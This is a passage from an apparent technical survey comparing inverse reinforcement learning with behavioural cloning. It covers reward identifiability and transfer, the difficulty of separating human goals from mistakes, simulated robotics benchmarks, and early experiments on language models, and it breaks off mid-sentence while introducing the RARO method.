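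| What the learner sees | What stays open | What the reward is still good for |
|---|---|---|
| The policy of a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Finding the best policy in the same environment |
| The policy of a noisily optimal expert | Shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes | Ranking all policies in the same environment |
| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | Only the scores of moves that are impossible there | The same, and environments that change only how likely the known outcomes are |
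| Comparisons without noise | At least the scale, and sometimes much more | Finding the best policy where chance plays no part |

As the last row shows, noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward than noiseless ones. Noiseless comparisons show that a person prefers A to B and B to C, but not whether the person would take B for certain over an even chance of A or C. If the noise has a known form, the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of each preference. Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

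Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the aim is only to match the expert in the original environment. But the first row assumes that the learner sees the expert's choice in every state, and real demonstrations cover only the states the expert visited. A perfect expert's demonstrations reveal almost nothing about the reward in other states, except that it doesn't make leaving the usual route worthwhile. This weakens the argument that IRL helps a policy recover from mistakes, because a policy that strays into a side street relies on the inferred reward to find its way back.

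### Why transfer is the hard case

Suppose roadworks swap the two exits at junction A, so that the left turn now leads to the back street and the right turn to the motorway. The learner plans a new route with the shaped values it stored for each turn. Left now earns $10-6=4$ points and right earns $0-13=-13$, so the taxi turns left and takes the slow back street. With the original reward it would have turned right, even though the two rewards led to identical behaviour before the roadworks.

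If the learner had instead scored each turn together with the place it leads to, the shaping formula would have given the 10 points to whichever turn reaches the motorway, and the cancellation would still work. But no right turn led to the motorway in the original city, so the demonstrations do not constrain the score of a right turn that does.

The problem can arise even without new kinds of move. Suppose a robot's grip succeeds 90 percent of the time in a simulator and 80 percent in reality. One reward gives the gripping action 1 point whatever happens. Another gives 102 points for success and −908 for failure. In the simulator both average 1 point, since $0.9\times102-0.1\times908=1$, so we cannot distinguish them from behaviour there. On the real robot the second averages −100. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, then for any average value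 you choose, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. The theorem requires a reward that depends on the outcome as well as the action, and it covers the worst case, whereas a learner that favours moderate scores would be unlikely to choose 102 and −908.

Reusing an inferred reward is much safer under some changes than others. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) note that a reward that ranks policies correctly still does so when only the starting point changes. Closing a road is also a fairly mild change, since shaping still adds the same amount to every remaining route. A new destination on the same map is fairly mild too, which may help explain why inferred rewards work well in Google Maps. A developer who hopes to reuse a reward should therefore ask what will change, because success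 with new destinations is little evidence of success with a new vehicle.

### More environments, or a reward that depends only on the state

One remedy is to watch the expert in more than one environment. At the altered junction, the driver who cares about time turns right, while the shaped scores predict a left turn, so a single day of observation there would expose the error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite earlier work by Amin and Singh showing that observing optimal behaviour under all possible dynamics resolves this kind of ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, studies experts who maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, and Skalse and colleagues credit it with showing that data from several tasks reduces the ambiguity. The extra environments have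 to differ in ways that make the candidate rewards predict different behaviour. A thousand more trips on the same roads, even to new destinations, would not reveal the shaping in our example.

AIRL, the method of Fu and colleagues, tries to get a transferable reward from one environment by restricting what the reward can express. Its classifier has the form

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s')+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),$$

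where $\pi$ is the learner's policy. Here $D$ estimates the probability that a move came from the expert. Without the restriction on $f$, perfect training would make it equal to the log-probability of the expert's action. As a reward, that amounts to an instruction to repeat the expert's turns, which is fine in the old city and useless in a new one. In the restricted version, $h$ absorbs the shaping and the developer keeps only $g$, which depends on the current state alone.

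The restriction helps because a state-only reward must give every turn at a junction the same score. It can include a shaping term only if all the places the taxi can reach in one step from any given place have equal potential. If the taxi can also wait where it is, each place must have the same potential as its neighbours. On a connected map, all the potentials are then equal and shaping adds only a constant. Fu and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a state-only reward that explains an optimal expert transfers to any dynamics, provided that the expert's true reward also depends only on the state. They also prove that no other kind of reward transfers to all dynamics.

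The AIRL experiments tested whether a reward learned in one environment could be used to train a new policy in another. In one task, the gap in a maze wall moved from the left side to the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently, while the IRL methods whose rewards also depended on actions led the new policy along the old, blocked path. In another task, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, then had to move with two of its legs shrunk and disabled. The policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned the body round and crawled, scoring 130. A policy copied by GAIL scored −59, and training on the true reward scored 316. The learned reward was therefore good enough to produce a new gait, but the resulting policy scored less than half as much as one trained on the true reward.

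A state-only reward can't represent preferences about actions, such as a taxi driver's dislike of hard left turns. When Fu and colleagues limited AIRL to state-only rewards in tests without transfer, its score on the half-cheetah, a standard running task, fell from 1,840 to 892, though it fell much less on the other three tasks. A developer who uses a state-only reward has to know in advance that the expert cares about where things end up and not about how they get there.

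### Goals and mistakes look the same

Everything so far assumed an expert who acts optimally or with simple random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and bias. The learner sees only the result, $\pi=p(R)$. Now define the opposite planner $-p$ as the one that does for any reward what $p$ would do for its negative. Then

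$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

A driver whose planner $p$ maximises $R$ makes the same turns as a driver whose planner minimises $-R$. This is true in every city, so observing more environments doesn't help, although it did with shaping. Any reward fits the behaviour if there are no limits on how the planner turns a reward into actions.

A natural reply is that the learner should prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Inserting two minus signs adds very little to a program, so simplicity can't separate a person's goals from their opposites. Some useless explanations are also about as short as a description of the behaviour itself:

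- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to take exactly the action they take, at every moment.
- The person wants the opposite and fails at every moment.

By contrast, a sensible account has to describe human error in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that a sensible account is therefore longer than the useless ones. They offer this last step as a conjecture, weaker than the result about minus signs, which holds for any reasonable programming language.

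All practical IRL algorithms assume that the expert is roughly competent, so none of them infers that taxi drivers are trying to be late. The theorem shows that this assumption must come from somewhere other than the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a *normative* assumption, and observe that people must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about who is making a mistake.

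### Why exceeding the expert takes extra information

Assuming that people are roughly competent rules out perverse explanations of their behaviour, but a learner can still mistake their errors for preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes random errors can't detect that the student was too optimistic about the time, and one that assumes the wrong bias may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah agreed that the usual noisy model treats a systematic mistake as something the person wanted to do.

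If nearly all drivers in a city overlook a short cut over a narrow bridge, a cloned policy will not use it either. With a flexible reward, IRL puts a penalty on the bridge, because that best explains why so few drivers use it, and the trained policy also avoids it. The correction for each road segment in the Google Maps model could learn such a penalty. If the learned penalty applies to narrow bridges in general, the policy will also avoid them in cities where drivers do use them, which is worse than copying.

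If the reward can express only time and distance, the policy may well take the bridge and beat the drivers, but only because the developer decided that nothing else about the bridge matters. If the drivers were avoiding the bridge because it floods, the policy does not reflect what they knew. Shah has said that IRL reduces to imitating the human by default, and that the hard part is outperforming the human, which requires some way to detect the human's mistakes.

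Random errors are less of a problem. If each driver occasionally takes a wrong turn, IRL treats these turns as noise when fitting the reward, and the policy trained on that reward leaves them out. This lets IRL outperform the individual expert, but a cloned policy that always takes its most probable action can remove the same errors. IRL has a clearer advantage when the expert knows what is good but can't plan far enough ahead to achieve it, provided the learner's model of the expert includes this limit.

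### How wrong the model of the expert can be

Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper compares how far an expert can depart from the standard models before the learned reward becomes unreliable. A learner that assumes a perfect expert has no guarantee under any departure from perfection. The *Boltzmann* model, in which better actions are more probable, tolerates far more. It still yields a reward with the right best policy for any expert who sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often, whatever the exact probabilities. The maximum-entropy model falls between the two. This supports the view that a crude model can be good enough, but the view breaks down for experts who choose wrongly most of the time, as the drivers who miss the bridge do.

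All of these models also assume a discount rate and dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the learner's discount rate or dynamics are wrong by any amount, nobody can guarantee a distance below 0.5. This is because shaping cancels only when the discount in its formula matches the one in use. If a junction has a potential of a million and the discount is off by 0.001, a thousand points fail to cancel, which can outweigh every real preference.

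Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. A noisy driver who prefers the motorway by 0.001 points takes it on 50.025 percent of trips, and one with the opposite preference takes it on 49.975 percent. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the observed policy is therefore enough to reverse the inferred ranking of the routes.

The worst cases in these examples are extreme, involving enormous potentials or an expert with almost no preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that, under their definition, a single bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out robustness. If the true reward is simple and the learner favours simple rewards, the bad pairs may never come up, and nobody has shown how often they do in practice. The results rule out a general guarantee and are a good reason to test an inferred reward before relying on it, but they don't imply that a typical inferred reward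 will be badly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has since examined both problems together.

### An attempt to learn the mistakes

A neural network might be able to learn people's biases if developers can't write them down. Shah and colleagues trained a network to act as the planner, which takes a map and a reward and produces a policy, and fitted it to simulated experts in small grid worlds. Some experts were optimal. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or inclined to give in to nearby temptations. Each type also had a noisy version, for twelve in all. They scored each inferred reward by how much true reward an optimal planner obtained by pursuing it, as a percentage of the maximum.

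| What the learner assumes or learns | All twelve experts | Optimal | Overconfident | Optimal with noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Assumes an optimal expert | 67 | 87 | 88 | 9 |
| Assumes a noisily optimal expert | 80 | 74 | 71 | 91 |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90 | 87 | 82 | 91 |
| Learns planner and reward together, starting from an optimal planner | 86 | 89 | 87 | 91 |
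| Learns both together, with no such start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Assumes an optimal expert, with an exact planner instead of a network | 72 | 98 | 98 | 9 |

The fifth row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without assuming that the expert was competent, the learner found a planner and a reward that together explained the behaviour, but the reward was worthless. On new maps, this learner still predicted 72 percent of the optimal expert's moves, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from an optimal planner. A developer who chose between the two by how well they predicted the expert would therefore have picked the one with the worthless reward.

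On average, learning the biases beat assuming the wrong model. The gain was largest for noisy experts who gave in to temptation, where learning from known rewards scored about 99 percent and assuming simple noise scored 75 to 77. But when the expert was optimal, using a network as the planner scored about 10 points lower than using an exact planner, and Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss far outweighed the benefit. The bottom row also suggests that the grid worlds limited the harm from bias. An overconfident expert usually still reaches the best square, which is nearly all the learner needs to know, so unmodelled noise did far more harm than overconfidence. Bias may do more harm in real tasks, and the study involved no real people.

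### Where the extra information can come from

Shah told Filan that he had mostly come to agree with the more modest approach of using a model that gives every action a reasonable probability and better actions higher probabilities. This is the Boltzmann model, and it fits the 2022 robustness result well. Shah still expected it to need more data than a correct model of the biases, and to go wrong where people make systematic errors.

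A biased expert can reveal more about their reward than a rational one, if the learner models the bias correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole, with rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which shows their preference to a learner that knows about the optimism.

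Comparisons and questions provide a different kind of evidence from demonstrations. Someone who never thought of taking the bridge can still recognise that route as better when shown both. A reward model trained on such answers can lead to better driving than the person's own wherever people judge routes better than they find them. Comparisons of short stretches of behaviour also determine the reward shaping that demonstrations leave ambiguous, under the conditions that Skalse and colleagues set out. It is still hard to separate people's goals from their mistakes, because answering is also behaviour, and people have biases when they judge as well as when they act. Combining sources of evidence helps most when their errors differ.

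Tasks with known rewards are even more valuable, because they let the learner study a person's mistakes separately from their goals. Such tasks are hard to find outside a laboratory, but economists can create them. Filan describes experiments that reward people with lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of the same prize as one, so they are worth exactly twice as much to anyone who maximises expected utility, whereas twice the money may not be worth twice as much. If people choose badly in these experiments, the experimenter knows that the choice was a mistake and can use it to interpret what the same people do when their goals are unknown.

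## Experiments in simulated control and robotics

Simulation makes it easy to set up robot tasks with known rewards. A researcher can train an expert on a reward, give its demonstrations to several learners without showing them the reward, and then use that reward to score them. In *Learning from demonstrations*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) asked whether it is worth estimating a reward when a classifier could predict the expert's actions directly. Little earlier work had addressed the question, and they described their own theoretical and experimental answers as partial. Later experiments gave a clearer answer for one kind of task, in which a robot must keep moving for a long time and the learner has only a handful of demonstrations.

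### Four demonstrations and 25 million steps of practice

Ho and Ermon compared behavioral cloning with their adversarial method, GAIL, on nine tasks. Most involved teaching a simulated half-cheetah, one-legged hopper, four-legged ant or humanoid to run or walk. Both methods trained the same small network on the same demonstrations.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
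| Half-cheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Half-cheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Arm reaching for a target | 4 | −11 | −67 | −4 |
| Arm reaching for a target | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

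With four demonstrations, GAIL matched the expert on the half-cheetah and the hopper, while cloning hardly worked. With 25, cloning had nearly caught up on the hopper. Cloning did better on the reaching task, where GAIL with four demonstrations scored below the −43 that an arm gets by moving at random. Reaching is a short, direct movement, so a cloned arm probably has little time to drift from the expert's path.

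The demonstrations contained less data than the table suggests. The researchers kept only about 50 state-action pairs from each run, so four demonstrations came to 200 pairs, and cloning trained on 140 of them because the rest were set aside to decide when to stop training. GAIL also trained on 25 million steps of simulated interaction for each of these running tasks and 75 million for the humanoid. The experiment shows that a great deal of simulated interaction can make up for very little expert data. It doesn't show how well cloning would have done with the complete recordings, and a roboticist with only four demonstrations would have no reason to discard most of the data.

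The cloning scores are also erratic. On a two-legged walker, cloning scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations and 1,264 with 18. Each figure seems to come from a single trained policy, so small differences in the table mean little.

### Why it helps to match the states the expert visits

Both methods would recover the expert's policy with unlimited data, but the difference between them is large when data is scarce. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) considered two explanations. The first is that IRL also matches the states the expert visits, whereas cloning matches only the expert's choices in those states. The second is that cloning mainly penalises a learner for missing things the expert does, while AIRL, the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues, mainly penalises it for doing things the expert never does.

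To separate the two, they built a variant of AIRL, called FAIRL, that measures mismatch in the same direction as cloning. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be how often a policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and let $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. FAIRL's objective then splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho_E(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho_E(s)\,\|\,\rho_\pi(s)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

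The last term is the cloning objective, so FAIRL differs from cloning only in the term for visited states. With four demonstrations of the ant, cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. The pattern was similar on the half-cheetah, hopper and walker, and with 16 or 32 demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that matching the states the expert visits accounts for most of IRL's advantage.

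This is good evidence about the direction of the mismatch, but it doesn't show that the learner needs a reward. A learner can match the expert's states only by practising, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the inferred reward from that of practice. DAgger, which uses the expert's corrections and no reward, did about as well as AIRL and FAIRL with 32 demonstrations. A roboticist whose expert is willing to keep giving corrections could get the same benefit without IRL.

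The cloning results are odd here too. On the walker, cloning's average score fell from 1,804 with four demonstrations to 726 with 32. More data should not make imitation worse, so the scores may partly reflect a badly trained baseline.

### What half a million agents revealed about adversarial imitation

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which design choices make adversarial imitation work. They varied more than 50 choices across ten combinations of task and dataset, with 11 demonstrations for each task, again keeping only every twentieth state-action pair. They compared versions of adversarial imitation only with one another, not with cloning, but their results affect how we should read the earlier comparisons.

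GAIL's usual reward, $-\log D$, is never negative. On the hopper, walker, ant and humanoid, a run can end early, typically when the robot falls. The reward is therefore biased toward survival, because the learner can collect more of it by staying upright, whether or not it moves like the expert. Orsini and colleagues found that the usual reward did much better than the alternatives on such tasks, and they attributed much of the learning to this bias. The usual reward's advantage disappeared when they corrected for the early endings. Ho and Ermon used the biased reward, so some of their success on these tasks may have come from an incentive to survive that cloning didn't have. Their half-cheetah result is less open to this doubt, since all half-cheetah runs last equally long.

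Rescaling the robot's sensor readings to a standard range often changed performance more than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Ho and Ermon had expected GAIL to learn much faster if it started from a cloned policy. Orsini and colleagues found that this helped very little in most tasks, because the cloned policy soon deteriorated while GAIL's classifier was still untrained.

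The most important result is that the settings that worked best with synthetic demonstrations were not the best with human ones. Nearly all of these experiments used synthetic demonstrations, which came from experts trained by reinforcement learning, but two tasks with a robot hand, opening a door and hammering a nail, also had recordings of a human operator. With the synthetic demonstrations, the classifier worked better if it saw the expert's actions as well as the states, and AIRL's reward was the best. With the human demonstrations, it was better to ignore the actions and use GAIL's reward.

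People pause to think, and the operator could stop when the door seemed open enough, whereas the agent always had to act for exactly 200 steps. The agent may therefore have been unable to match the human's states exactly. The study covered only two tasks, and it doesn't show whether human quirks harm IRL more than they harm cloning.

Cloning also behaves differently on human data. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) describes two patterns seen on real robots that simulations with scripted experts often fail to reproduce. Cloned policies often keep improving as they overfit the demonstrations, and they often fail completely without action chunking. Ho and Ermon stopped training the cloned policy when its error on held-out examples stopped falling, which could be too early on human demonstrations. Park and Levine built OCBench, a simulated benchmark whose scripted experts imitate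 key properties of human demonstrators, so that researchers can study such effects under controlled conditions.

### When cloning has enough data

Cloning looks much better in Arulkumaran and Lillrank's *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021). They gave each algorithm the same tuning budget and tested it on four simulated robots. The data came from partly trained agents, with a million steps for each robot. Arulkumaran and Lillrank kept one step in twenty, or about 50,000 state-action pairs per robot, 250 times as many as in Ho and Ermon's smallest experiments.

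| Score | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
| Cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | 936 | 1,299 | 1,114 | 536 |

Cloning beat GAIL and AIRL on three of the four robots. The best method overall was GMMIL, which replaces the classifier with a fixed measure of similarity $k$. It scores a state-action pair $x$ by

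$$r(x)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}k(x,x_i^{E})-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}k(x,x_j^{\pi}),$$

the average similarity to the expert's $M$ pairs minus the average similarity to the learner's own $N$ pairs. In half the tasks, tuning removed the second term. With nothing adversarial to train, GMMIL avoids much of GAIL's instability, though it needed over 10 gigabytes of memory, about ten times as much as the others.

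Arulkumaran and Lillrank recommend trying non-adversarial methods first. These include GMMIL, which also derives a reward from demonstrations and trains a policy on it, so the advice isn't to prefer cloning. But the results show that an IRL method can perform much worse than cloning when data is plentiful. On the walker, the reinforcement learning algorithm scored less than half as much as the demonstrations even with the true reward, so poor optimisation probably held back every method that used it. The adversarial methods might have done better with a stronger algorithm.

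The study doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data, because the simulator and the quality of the experts also differed from Ho and Ermon's. Arulkumaran and Lillrank also gave GAIL a different reward, to remove the bias towards survival. Still, the results are consistent with *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), which notes that simple cloning can match the expert on the standard running tasks with 64 demonstrations.

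### Using the demonstrations to guide practice

Ren and colleagues added noise to make those tasks hard enough for a comparison. The simulator replaced 1 percent of the learner's actions with random ones on the hopper, walker and ant (about ten in a 1,000-step run), and 2.5 percent on the humanoid. The learner then had to recover from disturbances as well as reproduce the expert's movements.

Their aim was to reduce the practice that IRL needs. In the standard loop, the learner looks for the best policy under each candidate reward, although the reward was chosen only because the expert scores higher on it than the learner. The best policy may look nothing like the expert, and it may change completely when the reward changes. Ren and colleagues prove that the search is unnecessary. Let $G_f(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return under reward $f$, and suppose that the algorithm tries rewards $f_1,\dots,f_K$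 and policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$. If $\bar\pi$ picks one of these policies at random for each run and $r$ is the true reward, then

$$G_r(\pi_E)-G_r(\bar\pi)\ \le\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[G_{f_k}(\pi_E)-G_{f_k}(\pi_k)\big]+\delta_K,$$

where $\delta_K$ shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The sum compares the learner with the expert, never with the best possible policy. The learner therefore only has to keep up with the expert on average.

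HyPE trains on a mixture of the learner's own steps and the expert's, so the learner sees good states from the start and doesn't have to find them by chance. A second method, HyPER, also learns a model of the environment and practises inside it, starting from states in the demonstrations. HyPE and HyPER scored highest on the four noisy running tasks. HyPER used 150,000 steps in the simulator, while the others had a million. Some of the work moves into the learned model, so HyPER reduces computation by less than it reduces simulator steps.

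The gain was clearest in a large maze that an ant-like robot must cross. GAIL-style methods and the other standard IRL baselines never reached the goal. HyPE made some progress, but it beat cloning only when the simulator could also reset the robot to states from the demonstrations. HyPER beat cloning without these resets, and it matched cloning with roughly a tenth of the interaction that HyPE needed with them. HyPE's result without resets shows that even a more efficient form of IRL can do worse than cloning when the task is hard to explore.

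Orsini and colleagues had also tried mixing in expert data, with only very minor gains. On the humanoid, even one expert step for every 256 of the learner's significantly hurt performance. They suspected that the classifier had memorised the few expert examples and gave them rewards that were too high. Ren and colleagues used more demonstrations, which may explain why mixing in expert data worked for them.

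### What a known reward adds

IRL can be only as useful as the reward it recovers, so it helps to know how much a learner would gain from the true reward. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares cloning with *offline* reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings without any practice. Both methods used the same recordings, but only offline reinforcement learning used the true reward. The table gives success rates or normalised scores, in percent.

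| Task | Cloning | Known reward, default settings | Known reward, tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open and grasp | 33 | 23 | 52 |
| Close, open and grasp | 17 | 20 | 50 |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 15 | 12 | 24 |
| Hammer a nail (human data) | 71 | 63 | 78 |
| Open a door (human data) | 86 | 70 | 79 |
| Cross a large maze | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With default settings, training with the known reward usually gave worse results than cloning. After tuning, it helped a lot on the three grasping tasks, slightly with the hammer, and not at all with the door or the large maze. Kumar and colleagues reported the best cloned policy from each training run, which favoured cloning.

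Kumar and colleagues explain the gains in terms of *critical states*, where only a few actions work. A robot crossing an open room can take many paths, but at a narrow doorway it must steer precisely. A learner can discover from the reward that most choices in the open room are equally good, whereas cloning trains it to reproduce each recorded choice. This advantage disappears if nearly every state is critical, as on a cliff path. Kumar and colleagues also prove that if the data comes from a perfect expert and nothing is known about the environment's structure, no offline method can do appreciably better than cloning in the worst case. The reward doesn't help in states missing from the recordings.

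The known reward was most valuable when the data included mistakes, because the learner could use it to distinguish failures from successes. On the grasping tasks, offline reinforcement learning trained on a mixture of both succeeded in 86 to 92 percent of attempts, compared with 15 to 33 percent for cloning trained on the same amount of pure expert data.

These gains are roughly an upper limit on what an inferred reward could add for a learner with the same recordings and algorithm, because an inferred reward at best ranks policies as the true reward does and more likely contains errors. The limit may not hold when the true reward only marks success at the end, as it did here, since an inferred reward that also credits intermediate progress may be easier to learn from. The limit also applies only to learning without practice. If a simulator is available, IRL should be compared with reinforcement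 learning on the true reward in that simulator.

### Where the comparison stands in 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments are several years old, and recent work on IRL has concentrated on making it more stable. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) replace adversarial training against a classifier with updates that, in theory, never make the demonstrations less likely under the model. They report matching or beating the best earlier methods on simulated control and robotics tasks, and on a model of real animal behaviour.

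Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attack the cost of the inner loop. Their method, TRIRL, proposes a change to the reward, then improves the policy only within a small distance of the previous one. The new policy isn't optimal for the proposed reward, but they prove that it is optimal for a reward that has changed less in the same direction. If $\epsilon$ is the size of the proposed change and $\eta$ measures how strongly the distance limit held the policy back, the right size is

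$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}=\frac{\epsilon}{1+\eta}.$$

With $\eta=4$, for example, TRIRL keeps a fifth of the change. The reward and policy then match again without a full round of reinforcement learning. This match is guaranteed to be exact only in theory, because in practice a classifier has to estimate how the learner differs from the expert.

On eight tasks, mostly with 30 demonstrations each, TRIRL's aggregate score was 2.4 times that of the leading imitation methods in the comparison, which included GAIL and AIRL. The main experiments left out cloning, so the figure measures progress within IRL. In two of the tasks, a simulated humanoid robot learned to walk and run from motion-capture recordings that contained no motor commands. Standard cloning can't use such recordings because it has no commands to copy, but IRL can if its reward depends only on how the body moves.

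Diwan and colleagues also tested whether the learned reward could train a new policy in both the original environment and a changed one. Scores near 1 are close to the expert's.

| Task and change | TRIRL: original training | TRIRL: fresh policy, same environment | TRIRL: fresh policy, changed environment | AIRL: changed environment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maze, flipped | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
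| Ant, two legs disabled | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Half-cheetah, headwind | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Half-cheetah, gravity of Mars | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

TRIRL's rewards transferred much better than AIRL's, though TRIRL's score fell sharply under Martian gravity. AIRL's rewards did poorly even when the environment stayed the same. On the ant, AIRL scored 0.59 in its original training, but a new policy trained on the finished reward scored only 0.10. A reward that worked for one learner may be useless to the next, so a developer who wants to keep a reward should first test it on a new policy.

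Cloning has also changed, because robot developers now use much larger datasets and policies that plan several actions at once. Beating a small network trained on 140 examples is therefore weak evidence that IRL would beat these systems. The *Physical AI* survey still begins its account of imitation with cloning, and it cites a comparison in which learning from human demonstrations solved tasks that the competing reinforcement learning methods could not.

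### What the benchmarks leave out

In these studies, IRL did best when demonstrations were few, tasks were long and simulation took little compute. The simulator matters most, because IRL replaces expert data with trial and error. Ho and Ermon's 25 million steps amount to 25,000 runs of 1,000 steps, which is routine in simulation but impractical for most physical robots.

The benchmarks also favour IRL because a simple reward that explains the expert exists from the start. The running experts maximised a reward that someone had written down, often little more than a bonus for moving forward, and the researchers used the same reward for the final scores. A novelist or a scientist may be pursuing something that no reward the learner can represent would capture, and researchers would have no known reward to check the result against.

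The policies in most of these experiments also began with random weights and had to learn how to move at all, whereas a pretrained language model can already write a plausible answer and has no dynamics to learn. Large gains on the half-cheetah are therefore little reason to expect large gains on text. A fair test on open-ended work would need human experts, a trusted measure of success that the learners never see, and a behavioral cloning baseline that starts from the same pretrained model.

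## Experiments on language models trained from demonstrations alone

Researchers can easily give SFT and IRL the same pretrained language model and the same expert answers, so the comparison is fairer than in many of the robot benchmarks. In 2024, they reported small gains for IRL over SFT. In 2025, they reported much larger ones, but the IRL models were now reasoning before they answered, so it was harder to tell how much of the gain came from the inferred reward.

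### Small gains in 2024

Wulfmeier and colleagues used a version of IQ-Learn that differs from SFT by a single term. Suppose that an expert answer continues the text $s$ with the token $a$, giving the longer text $s'$. For each such token the method minimises

$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma V(s')\big]^2.$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary SFT. The expression in square brackets is the model's implicit reward for the token, so the extra term discourages extreme rewards. Li and colleagues' proof that SFT and IRL coincide does not include such a penalty, so the two methods can produce different models here.

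On English-to-German translation, a small PaLM 2 model scored 32.3 BLEU after SFT and 34.6 after IQ-Learn with the $\lambda$ that did best on separate development data. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The gains on summaries and school mathematics were also modest. Output variety improved more clearly, at least for the T5 models.

Part of the benefit seems to be protection against overfitting. On the smallest subsets of a news-summary dataset, SFT models got worse as training went on, while IQ-Learn models didn't. This is useful to a developer with few demonstrations, but a method could prevent overfitting without learning what the experts cared about.

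Letting the model practise on its own text made its answers more varied but barely more accurate. Wulfmeier and colleagues illustrated a likely reason with a toy maze. Practice raised the agent's success rate by more than 11 percent when it could return to its path after a wrong move, but the difference was much smaller when it couldn't. A language model is like the second agent because it can't delete a token it has written.

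*Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) used demonstrations to train a classifier. According to *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), this classifier worked well for picking the best of several sampled answers, but the study did not train a policy and a classifier against each other or try tasks that need much reasoning. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov's own method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), uses this adversarial training, and they apply it to reasoning tasks.

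### How RARO trains a policy and a critic together

Most collections of expert work contain the finished answer and none of the thinking behind it. This is awkward for cloning. If a model writes some reasoning $z$ before its answer $a$ to a question $q$, the probability of the answer is a sum over every possible piece of reasoning,

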